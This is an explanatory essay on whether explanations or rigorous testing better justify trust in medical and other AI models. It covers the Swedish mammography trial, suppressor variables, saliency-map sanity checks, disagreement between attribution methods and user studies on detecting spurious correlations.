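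Afroogh and colleagues consider whether experts could check the explanations instead. They answer that an expert who endorses an unfaithful explanation only gives it authority. The objection holds for experts who judge an explanation by its plausibility, but less so for those who test it by changing the input. Afroogh and colleagues also admit that their own expert panels could have the biases of their discipline, delay useful systems, or be controlled by powerful interests.

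### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The comparison with medicines is older than their paper. The philosopher Alex London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would prevent recurrence, and it took clinical trials to show that this was false. Many people expected high doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but in one large trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had higher rates of cancer and death.

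London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, as in much of medicine, careful testing is a better basis for trust than an explanation of why something should work. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because people can understand how it works, it will miss some patients' diagnoses as a result.

He proposes that regulators limit each system to the tasks it has passed tests for, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. By this standard, the pneumonia model was sound for predicting deaths under existing care, but using it to decide whom to send home would have been a mistake. This answers the asthma case well, but it requires someone to notice that the two tasks differ, and the team in the 1990s noticed by reading a rule.

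Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of Afroogh's co-authors, and two colleagues had already argued in 2021 for rigorous validation instead of explanations of individual decisions. Cinà and colleagues summarise part of their case as follows. Explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour, but a doctor often can't tell whether the explanation for one patient is sensible and has to fall back on intuition. Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mostly to images, since a doctor can make sense of a glucose level more easily than a patch of pixels. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* adds that intuition can also lead a doctor to dismiss a sound model because its explanation conflicts with what she knows.

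### What the tests would be

To test the infection warning properly, the hospital would start with records from other hospitals, including some that order blood cultures under different rules, because the network may depend on those orders. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4% of machine-learning studies in high-impact medical informatics journals test a model on outside data.

The hospital would also break down the results by age, sex, ethnicity and illness, because a good average can hide a group for whom the warning fails. This takes a lot of data. Suppose the records include 20 infected patients with kidney disease and the warning catches 16 of them. That is 80%, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

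In a stress test, testers deliberately change the inputs, for example by deleting the white-cell count, adding typing errors, or changing only "culture ordered" to "not ordered". If changing the culture order lowers the predicted risk from 0.80 to 0.15, they have found the shortcut. The same calculation could serve as a counterfactual explanation of that patient's result, so testing and explaining are less separate than the debate makes them seem. But a tester has to think of changing the culture order, whereas an attribution method scores every feature, whether or not anyone suspects it.

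Next, the hospital could run the network on new patients without showing staff its warnings, and compare them with laboratory results. If that went well, it could run a randomised trial in which only some wards receive the warnings. The trial matters because an accurate system may still not help anyone. Afroogh and colleagues mention a system called Kuro that was 90% accurate but had only 10% user engagement. Even after a successful trial, the hospital would have to keep monitoring the warnings, since patients, equipment and working habits change.

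### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the strongest tests of a medical AI system so far. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. With AI, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

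The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
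| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the difference could be due to chance. But the trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, and 1.18 is just within that limit. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening.

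Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may still have helped the women, but some of the tumours might never have caused harm. Results from later screening rounds should make this clearer.

The trial produced this evidence without anyone having to know why the software gave a mammogram a score of 10, which is a point in favour of testing. However, the marks on the images resemble a simple heat map, and the trial tested the software, the marks and the radiologists together. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the results reveal little about how the software would perform alone. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* makes a similar distinction. It finds the case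 against black boxes that act autonomously compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

The trial took place in one country with one type of mammography machine, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so nobody can check whether the system worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups. The software has also changed since the trial, which used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. This is probably an improvement, but the newer version is not exactly what the trial tested.

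Monitoring in routine use can fill some of these gaps. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings when Denmark introduced AI, and a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain. Such results should not all be averaged, either. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against combining the Swedish trial with two other prospective studies because they asked different questions. One of the studies, for example, replaced one of the two radiologists with AI.

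### Conditions nobody thought to test

Mammography suits this approach unusually well, because doctors can find out fairly soon who has cancer, and screening programmes include huge numbers of women. Other systems face conditions that are harder to include in a test. A trial of the infection warning would not reveal the network's shortcut if every hospital in the trial ordered cultures only for patients who looked ill. Tests can also miss rare faults. If testers see no serious failures in 300 patients, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or 500 patients a year in a hospital group that admits 50,000.

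Cinà and colleagues add that trials are slow and expensive and often include patients who differ from those in ordinary practice. They would use explanations to reject clinically implausible models before a trial starts, which could protect patients from a bad model. They also think the comparison with drugs is weak. Hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because operators need to know something about how the machine works to control its failures. Doctors may have to accept that nobody knows how lithium works, but they would still rather know. Drugs also differ from models in that aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, whereas the network's output depends partly on how each hospital's staff order tests and record the results.

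Supporters of testing can reply that explanations have gaps too, since people read only a few of them and may not recognise a fault. Monitoring can reveal a failure even if nobody predicted its cause. This reply is strong where the hospital learns the true outcome quickly and can switch the system off, but weaker where the first failures are deaths or the outcome takes years to appear.

### Reasons for the person affected

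Suppose a lender's model is right 95% of the time in every group of applicants. An applicant who is refused a loan can't tell whether the model was wrong about her, and the 95% figure gives her nothing to dispute. She may deserve a reason even where no law requires the lender to give one.

Some critics of explanation accept this. HealthExec, a trade news site, quotes a 2021 article by Babic and colleagues, who think enthusiasm for explainability in healthcare is probably overstated. But in some cases they would accept a less accurate model as "the price we pay for procedural fairness". They want a model that is interpretable from the start, with clear procedures and reasons, because giving someone an invented reason is no fairer than giving no reason. The objection therefore supports Rudin's view more than it supports post-hoc explanations.

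In *Explainability won't save AI*, published by Brookings, Jessica Newman describes how students in England learned that an algorithm had assigned their exam grades partly from their schools' past results. The algorithm was simple, and knowing how it worked made the students angry because it favoured rich schools. Newman takes this as evidence that explanations don't create trust by themselves. The students also needed to know how their grades were decided in order to object to the method, and they could not have learned this from the algorithm's average accuracy.

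How much an explanation matters depends on the decision. A woman whose mammogram scores 10 has it read by a second radiologist, and she needs a correct diagnosis more than an explanation. A lender could meet some of the demand for reasons by publishing its test results and having refusals reviewed by a person with the authority to reverse them, but that person would still need grounds for changing the decision.

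### Using explanations to decide what to test

Many organisations already use explanations and tests together. Brookings describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explainable AI. Engineers mostly used the explanations as "sanity checks" and to look for misleading correlations, and few organisations showed them to the people affected. Ward's *Interpretability techniques* sets out a procedure for people who have to show that a system is safe. They first decide what someone needs to understand about the system, such as the cause of an accident. They then choose a method that can provide this, and check that its explanations suit the audience and are faithful to the system.

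Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes adding explanations to the safety documents that England's health service already requires. These include a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how to control it, and a safety case, which contains the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For the infection warning, a global summary of SHAP scores might show that culture orders strongly influence its predictions. The safety officer would record this as a hazard. The developers would then alter the orders in test records and test the network at a hospital with a different policy, and the results would go into the safety case. Once the warning was in use, staff would track its accuracy and any change in the features it relied on.

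Gigiu's framework is a proposal with a simulated example. At one stage, developers check that explanations of individual decisions agree with what clinicians expect, and count agreement as evidence that the model is sound. This is a weak point, because an unfaithful explanation could easily pass the check. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that post-hoc explanations are unstable and have had too little clinical validation. Even if culture orders don't appear in the summary, the safety officer should have the developers test what happens when the hospital changes its policy.

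## Whether a highlighted feature means what readers take it to mean

A doctor who sees that temperature contributed 0.35 to her patient's estimated risk could take this to mean that the network's output depends on temperature, that temperature is informative about infection, or that a high temperature causes infection. The third reading is wrong, since the infection causes the fever. The first two are both true of temperature, so she has no reason to notice that they are different claims, but for other features one can be true while the other is false.

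| Claim | How someone could check it | Is it true of blood-culture orders? |
|---|---|---|
| The output depends on the feature | Change the feature in a patient's record, leave the rest alone, and run the model again | Yes, if the network has learned the shortcut |
| The feature is informative about the answer | See whether the answer varies with the feature in the data | Yes, as long as doctors order cultures mainly for patients they suspect of infection |
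| The feature causes the outcome | Change the feature in the world, or know enough about the causes to predict the result | No |

### A high score for a feature that carries no information

Haufe and colleagues use a small example to show that a model's output can depend on a feature that carries no information about the answer on its own. Let Y be the answer, let X2 be a number independent of Y, and let X1 = Y − X2. A model that adds the two features gets every answer right, because X1 + X2 = Y. X2 alone is useless for predicting Y, since cases with X2 = 3 have the same mix of answers as all other cases. But X1 is a noisy version of the answer, and adding X2 removes the noise. A feature like X2 is called a *suppressor variable*.

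When Y = 1 and X2 = 3, X1 is −2 and the model returns −2 + 3 = 1. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Both weights are 1, so if both averages are 0, X2 gets a score of 3 and X1 gets −2. Anyone who read these scores as evidence about Y would conclude that X2 is the main reason for the answer and that X1 counts against it. But if X2 were −3 and Y were still 1, X1 would be 4 and the signs of the scores would be reversed.

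Conditional Shapley values don't solve the problem. Suppose Y is 1 or −1 equally often, and X2 follows a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 3. If X2 becomes known first, the expected output stays at 0, and X1 then adds 1. If X1 becomes known first, the expected output falls to −0.22, because an X1 value of −2 is somewhat more common when Y is −1, and X2 then adds 1.22. Averaged over the two orders, X2 scores 0.61 and X1 scores 0.39, so X2 still gets the higher score.

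Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model compares each patient's reading with what is usual at that age. An explanation that scores the model's features by importance would therefore include age, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that older people get the disease more often. Age is a suppressor here, meaning that it improves the prediction without being related to the disease. Lighting and weather can be suppressors in photographs.

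### Which methods give credit to suppressors

Haufe and colleagues say a method has the *statistical association property* if it marks a feature as important only when that feature is statistically associated with the answer. Most popular methods lack this property, but Haufe and colleagues argue that a method needs it for most of the purposes people have in mind, including checking models against expert knowledge.

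Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a slightly more realistic case. One feature is the answer, 1 or −1, plus noise, and the other is only noise. The two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The best linear model gives the noise feature a weight of −c × s₁/s₂ for each unit of weight on the informative feature. With c = 0.8, s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, the noise feature's weight is 2.4 times as large in magnitude, so a reader looking at a list ranked by size of weight would see the noise feature first.

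Plain gradients return these weights, and LIME returns something roughly proportional to them. Wilming and colleagues found that both kinds of SHAP values, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations also involve the suppressor. So does *permutation importance*, which measures how much shuffling a feature's values among the cases lowers a model's accuracy. Haufe and colleagues add layer-wise relevance propagation to the list.

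A few methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. One, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example where X1 = Y − X2, the output equals Y, so X2's covariance with it is zero and X1's is positive. Another method, FIRM, measures how much the average output varies with the feature's value. Wilming and colleagues say these methods succeed because they use the training data as well as the model. According to Haufe and colleagues, newer versions of Pattern work for non-linear models and for individual decisions.

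The association property can also be too strict. Suppose an alarm sounds when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. A method with the property could not treat either switch as important, because neither is informative by itself, even though together they determine whether the alarm sounds. Wilming and colleagues call their definition tentative and say interacting features need further work. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and likely to differ between applications, and recommends running simulations with realistic data from one's own field.

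### The reply that the scores describe the function

Defenders of these methods can answer that the scores are meant to describe the model, not the data. Chen and colleagues call such scores "true to the model". If someone changes X2 from 3 to 0 in the record and leaves X1 at −2, the output falls from 1 to −2, a drop of exactly the 3 that X2 received as its score. An engineer deciding which of a hospital's sensors must never fail needs to know how much the output changes when a single input changes.

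Sarpong and Commey similarly think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because each is correct relative to its own assumptions. They also warn readers not to treat attribution scores as causal effects. For most methods, that reading would require strong assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state.

The reply supports the claim that the output depends on the feature, but it requires dropping the claims that the feature is informative and that it causes anything, which are often what readers want to know. Ribeiro and colleagues hoped that a doctor could compare a list of symptoms with her medical knowledge and decide whether to trust a diagnosis. But that knowledge is about which symptoms go with which diseases, so if she sees age near the top of the list for a disease unrelated to age, she may reject a model that is working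 correctly.

Even the word "depends" can mislead, because if X2 changes in the world, and not just in the record, X1 changes with it and the output stays the same. For instance, as a patient gets older, her blood pressure rises by the usual amount and the model's estimate doesn't change. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such examples call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

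### What follows for checking bias and shortcuts

Suppose a written test understates the ability of applicants who take it in a second language by 5 points, and a hiring model has learned to add 5 points for them. An attribution method will correctly attribute part of the prediction to the applicant's language. An auditor might report this as bias, but if the employer then deleted the feature, the model would underrate these applicants. If the test were fair to everyone, the same 5 points would give second-language applicants an unearned advantage. The attribution scores for language could look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the auditor has to compare the predictions with how well people in each group later did the job.

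The same difficulty arises with shortcuts. A heat map of an X-ray might highlight a blank corner. The network may have learned that this corner has a particular shade in images from a hospital with more sick patients. Or it may be using the corner to correct for the exposure of the whole image, as a good radiographer might. Wilming and colleagues note that explanation methods don't distinguish between these roles. A developer can check whether the corner alone predicts the disease, in which case the network has probably learned a shortcut.

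If it doesn't, the corner may be a suppressor, but the model could still fail in use. The correction works only while the corner keeps the same relationship to the rest of the image, and a new X-ray machine might change that relationship. Either way, she now knows where to test, and she has to include images from other machines.

### Scrambling the network

All of this assumes that the scores describe the model faithfully. When a heat map highlights something absurd, either the network or the explanation method could be at fault, and Nauta and colleagues point out that readers can't tell which from the map. Readers also can't tell from a sensible-looking map whether the network or the method is faulty.

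Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the right explanation. They took a trained image network and replaced its parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, which destroys what the network has learned. If a method's heat map hardly changes, it can't have depended on what the network had learned, and it won't help anyone debug the network.

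Plain gradients passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from the network's last image-processing layer. *Guided backpropagation* failed. It is a popular variant of gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a network.

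Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several parts of a network and found that its integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird. The ranking of pixels by the size of their scores also stayed similar. But when they took the signs of the scores into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the scrambling began. Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline, so the picture itself shows through in the map. People who judge such a map by eye may therefore mistake features of the picture for evidence of what the network uses.

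In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. A network trained on shuffled labels can only memorise them, so it does no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) dispute how much these tests prove, arguing that the choice of images affected the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one may both highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from a particular group, here the espresso. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted only the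 espresso for the trained network but highlighted both photographs for networks without this training, so guided backpropagation passed. They accept that a useful method must be sensitive to the model, but they think the test may be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) also object, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, that the test favours noise. Maps score well on the test if they change a lot, and a map of random dots changes completely every time. They prove this for a common measure of image similarity, and suggest that it partly explains why gradients, which are noisy in deep networks, do well.

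Binder and colleagues also show that scrambling may leave much of a network's behaviour intact. Many networks have connections that skip layers. When they scrambled one layer of such a network, its outputs for 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. In a different test, which blurs the highest-scoring regions and measures how far the output drops, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat gradients. Several of the researchers had helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, but their argument about noise doesn't depend on which method one prefers.

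Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to pass or fail methods, not to rank those that pass. This seems right, because a method that ignores the model is useless for checking it, but responding to the model doesn't guarantee that a method describes it well. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the test's results also depend on how the experimenter scrambles the parameters.

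*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, still lists the scrambling test as a test of faithfulness. It also describes a complementary test, in which the experimenter shifts the input and adjusts the model so that its behaviour stays the same. The explanation should then stay the same too.

Tests that blur or remove features can show whether a model's output depends on a feature, but not whether the feature is informative. Removing X2 from the model that adds X1 and X2 makes the predictions worse, so X2's high score counts as faithful, but this doesn't make X2 informative.

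### When methods disagree

Another way to judge an explanation is to compare it with one from a second method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists cared mostly about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Almost all thought it pointless to compare the scores themselves, because different methods calculate different quantities.

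Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose one method's top three features for a patient are, in order, temperature, heart rate and white cells, and another's are temperature, age and heart rate. Two of the three features match, so *feature agreement* is 2/3. Only temperature is in the same position, so *rank agreement* is 1/3. Two stricter versions also require the signs to match, and the last two compare how the methods order a chosen set of features.

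Krishna and colleagues applied six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, to models of tables, news text and photographs. For a neural network trained on seven features of 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Feature agreement was somewhat higher than most other measures, but it could not fall below 0.6, because any two lists of the top five out of seven features share at least three. On the news texts, rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches of the image similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and a smoothed version of plain gradients had a correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels.

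These numbers don't show how often any method is wrong. For the model that adds X1 and X2, plain gradients give both features a score of 1, because a small change in either has the same effect. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give −2 and 3. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Krishna and colleagues' results partly fit this reading. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed closely with smoothed gradients, and integrated gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input. The two pairs disagreed with each other.

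When explanations disagree, people often don't know how to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They chose SHAP in about two-thirds of the conflicts that included it. A vendor free to choose among methods could pick the one whose list of features looks most innocent. Developers can also build models whose explanations conceal what the models rely on.

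*GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreements between explanation methods to how they fill in missing features and how they divide the credit when features interact. It then searches for regions of the data where the explanations agree. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, examines how different ways of altering an image affect the scores. It treats strong disagreement as a warning but adds that methods can agree and all be wrong. For example, SHAP and integrated gradients both give X2 a score of 3, but X2 is not informative, and their agreement would not confirm that it was.

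Explanations can also differ because the models do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) kept the explanation method fixed and compared models that gave the same yes-or-no predictions. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, the two models' SHAP feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, while linear and tree-based models often disagreed with each other. Both kinds of model rated one defendant high-risk, but the main reason was earlier convictions in one and age in the other.

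Two models can give the same yes-or-no answers and still calculate different probabilities, so their explanations should differ. The difference is no evidence against SHAP, but it does count against treating a model's explanation as a fact about the defendant. The court would have given him a different reason for the same decision if it had bought the other model.

### What the scores cannot guarantee

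*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that methods whose scores add up neatly can't guarantee correct answers to some simple questions about a model, though such scores may seem more trustworthy than others. These questions include whether raising a patient's temperature slightly would raise her estimated risk, and whether small changes from her current temperature would affect the estimate at all.

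The theorem covers any method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores for an input x add up to the model's output for x minus the model's average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

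The result also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the feature can take a range of values around its present one, and that some baseline inputs lie outside the neighbourhood in question. The second is that a model's behaviour near x doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. More exactly, for any behaviour near x, the set of possible models must include some that behave that way there and follow simple straight-line pieces further away. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to meet this second assumption.

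Now suppose a reader wants to decide between two possible behaviours near x, such as "the output rises with temperature" and "the output falls with temperature", and sees only the scores. Her *sensitivity* is the probability of detecting a falling output that she can guarantee whichever such model she faces. Her *specificity* is the corresponding guarantee that she won't report a falling output when it is rising. The theorem states that

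specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 and 0.5, which already reaches this limit.

The proof relies on the fact that a model's behaviour far from the patient can produce any score, whatever the model does near her. If a model uses only temperature, the other features don't affect temperature's score because the method is linear, and that score is the output minus the average output because the method is complete. Suppose two such models give a risk of 0.6 for a patient with a temperature of 39°C, and half of the baseline patients are within half a degree of her. One model returns 0.6 throughout that range. The other rises from 0.4 to 0.8 across it and also averages 0.6 there. If both average 0.2 for everybody else, the overall average is 0.4, and both models give temperature a score of 0.2. If both average 0.6 for everybody else, both scores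 are zero. The reader therefore can't tell from the score whether a slightly higher temperature would change the risk. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a pair of models exists for any two behaviours near the patient and any score.

In one study of which patients clinical trials should admit, researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on the overall result. That conclusion doesn't follow from the values alone.

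The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every model in the set, so a method could still do well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to find the true effect, and tried to predict that effect from the scores. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, which makes sense because they describe how the model behaves near the input. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the features there were single pixels, and few people would ask about the effect of one pixel.

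The result doesn't hold for linear models, where all the methods recover the model's behaviour exactly. Gradients also correctly answer questions about extremely small changes. The proof needs features with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't cover a yes-or-no entry like "culture ordered". SHAP was designed to divide up the difference from an average, not to predict the effect of a small change. Still, many people read the scores as predictions of such effects, and the theorem shows that this reading isn't justified in general.

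Bilodeau and colleagues suggest asking the model directly. To find out whether the output responds to a feature, run the model many times with slightly different values and see whether it changes. If the output can't change more than L times as fast as the feature, n runs will detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a probability of 92%. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features that might act together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the researchers estimate about 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%. This is affordable once somebody suspects a particular watermark.

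### Benchmarks with known answers

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* reports tests on artificial data built to include suppressors, which several methods failed to reject. Haufe and colleagues list many later benchmarks, including images with non-linear patterns and a gender-balanced set of texts for measuring bias in the explanations themselves. They also cite a controlled study in which methods favoured eye-catching parts of an image. It made little difference whether those parts carried information about the answer, were irrelevant, or had been absent from the training images. Such methods would often highlight what a person was already looking at.

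The correct answer in such a benchmark depends on which claim is being tested. If the right answer is the set of informative features, SHAP fails on the model that adds X1 and X2, because it gives X2 the highest score. If the right answer is the set of features that affect the calculation, SHAP passes and Pattern fails, because Pattern gives X2 a score of zero. Wilming and colleagues make a related point about a benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues intended mainly for understanding a model's internal workings. Good results on it suggest that a method can help with debugging, but not that it can discover real-world effects. A hospital that chooses a method by its benchmark score should look up what the benchmark counted as correct. To find out whether its infection warning relies on culture orders, the hospital needs a method that reports what affects the calculation. It can then use its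 own records to find out what the orders mean.

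## Whether people find faults and decide better with explanations

Suppose the hospital's method correctly reports what its network calculates and lists blood-culture orders first. Somebody still has to notice them, see why they are a problem and act. Like DARPA's evaluators, researchers who test explanations on people measure several outcomes: satisfaction, trust, warranted reliance (following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong) and success in finding faults. A good result on one of these outcomes is weak evidence about the others.

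### Faults that nobody has mentioned

Julius Adebayo, whose team proposed the scrambling test, later led an experiment on finding faults. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. The researchers wanted to know whether explanations would show her that the model is defective.

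To be sure which models were faulty, the researchers created the faults themselves. They used hand X-rays, which a model had to sort by stage of bone development, as well as knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. They altered the training images for one class by adding a hospital tag, adding a striped pattern or blurring the background, so that a network could recognise that class by the alteration alone.

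The researchers checked each network with a *spurious score*. They pasted the tag onto every image that didn't have it and that the network didn't assign to the tagged class. The score is the share of these images that the network then assigned to the tagged class, so if 180 out of 200 switched, the score would be 0.9. The researchers called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the alterations, and sound if it was below 0.1 for all three alterations and every class.

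They then compared heat maps from faulty and sound networks, using a standard measure of how similar two images look. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays with four methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (a smoothed version of plain gradients), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

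| Measure | What it compares | A good method scores | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fault | The faulty network's map of an altered image, and an ideal map that highlights only the alteration | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Unknown fault | The faulty and the sound network's maps of an ordinary image | Low | 0.35–0.39; guided backpropagation 0.75 | 0.24–0.29; guided backpropagation 0.64 |
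| False alarm | The faulty and the sound network's maps of an altered image | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The first row supports the researchers who have found shortcuts with heat maps. If the engineer looks at an image with a tag, the map will usually highlight the tag, though it won't do the same for a blurred background. But maps from sound networks, which ignored the tag, also tended to highlight it, so an engineer could reject a sound network.

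Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second row that heat maps can't reveal a fault when the engineer has only ordinary images. The figures fit this conclusion poorly, because for three of the four methods the two networks' maps were only weakly similar on the researchers' own scale. But the engineer has only one network, so she has no second map to compare. The maps of two sound networks might also differ this much, and then the difference wouldn't be a sign of a fault.

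The other methods had a similar limitation. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but its scores for medically meaningful concepts, such as the wrist, didn't reveal the fault. A program that automatically proposes concepts picked out the tag in only a quarter of the images. To find the fault with influence functions, the engineer would have to choose a test image that has a tag and notice that the most influential training images have tags too. If she checked only whether those training images belonged to the right class, a faulty network could look better than a sound one.

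### What 200 people made of the explanations

The same team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Answers ran from 1, "definitely not", to 5, "definitely". The researchers warned one of two randomly assigned groups about possible artefacts in the images. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, and the rest also saw one of three kinds of explanation. These are the median answers.

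| Explanation | No warning, sound model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, sound model | Warning, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants conclusively rejected the faulty models only when they had been given a warning and used TCAV. Been Kim, who led the development of TCAV, was on the team, but the result makes sense regardless, because TCAV gives a number for "tag" as a named concept, and someone warned about tags knows which number to look at.

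The results in this table are less bleak than the paper's title. Among people who had no warning, those with explanations gave the faulty models a median rating of 3, against 4 for those without, and the paper reports these differences as statistically significant. People shown SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations still gave the sound models a 4, so they were more doubtful only of the faulty ones. People shown influence functions gave both kinds of model a 3. In a hospital, a 3 might be enough to make someone investigate, though it is not a rejection.

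Medians on a five-point scale are a coarse measure, though. People who got a warning but no explanations preferred the faulty models to the sound ones, which is hard to explain except as noise. A recommendation also doesn't show whether the participant had identified the fault or just felt uneasy.

### A program that reads the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected in a reply the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. In their own test with simple shapes, heat maps of random noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known fault, and perfect maps scored 1.

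They propose instead to measure how well a classifier can tell faulty networks from sound ones by their explanations. For each artefact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to recognise shapes. They gave a classifier explanations from 70 networks of each kind, labelled "faulty" or "sound", and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. If the explanations contained no information about the fault, the classifier would be right half the time. It was right between 57% and 100% of the time, depending on the images, the artefact and the explanation method. Integrated gradients did best. On one set of images, the classifier identified the faulty networks from their integrated gradients heat maps in about 99% of cases or more.

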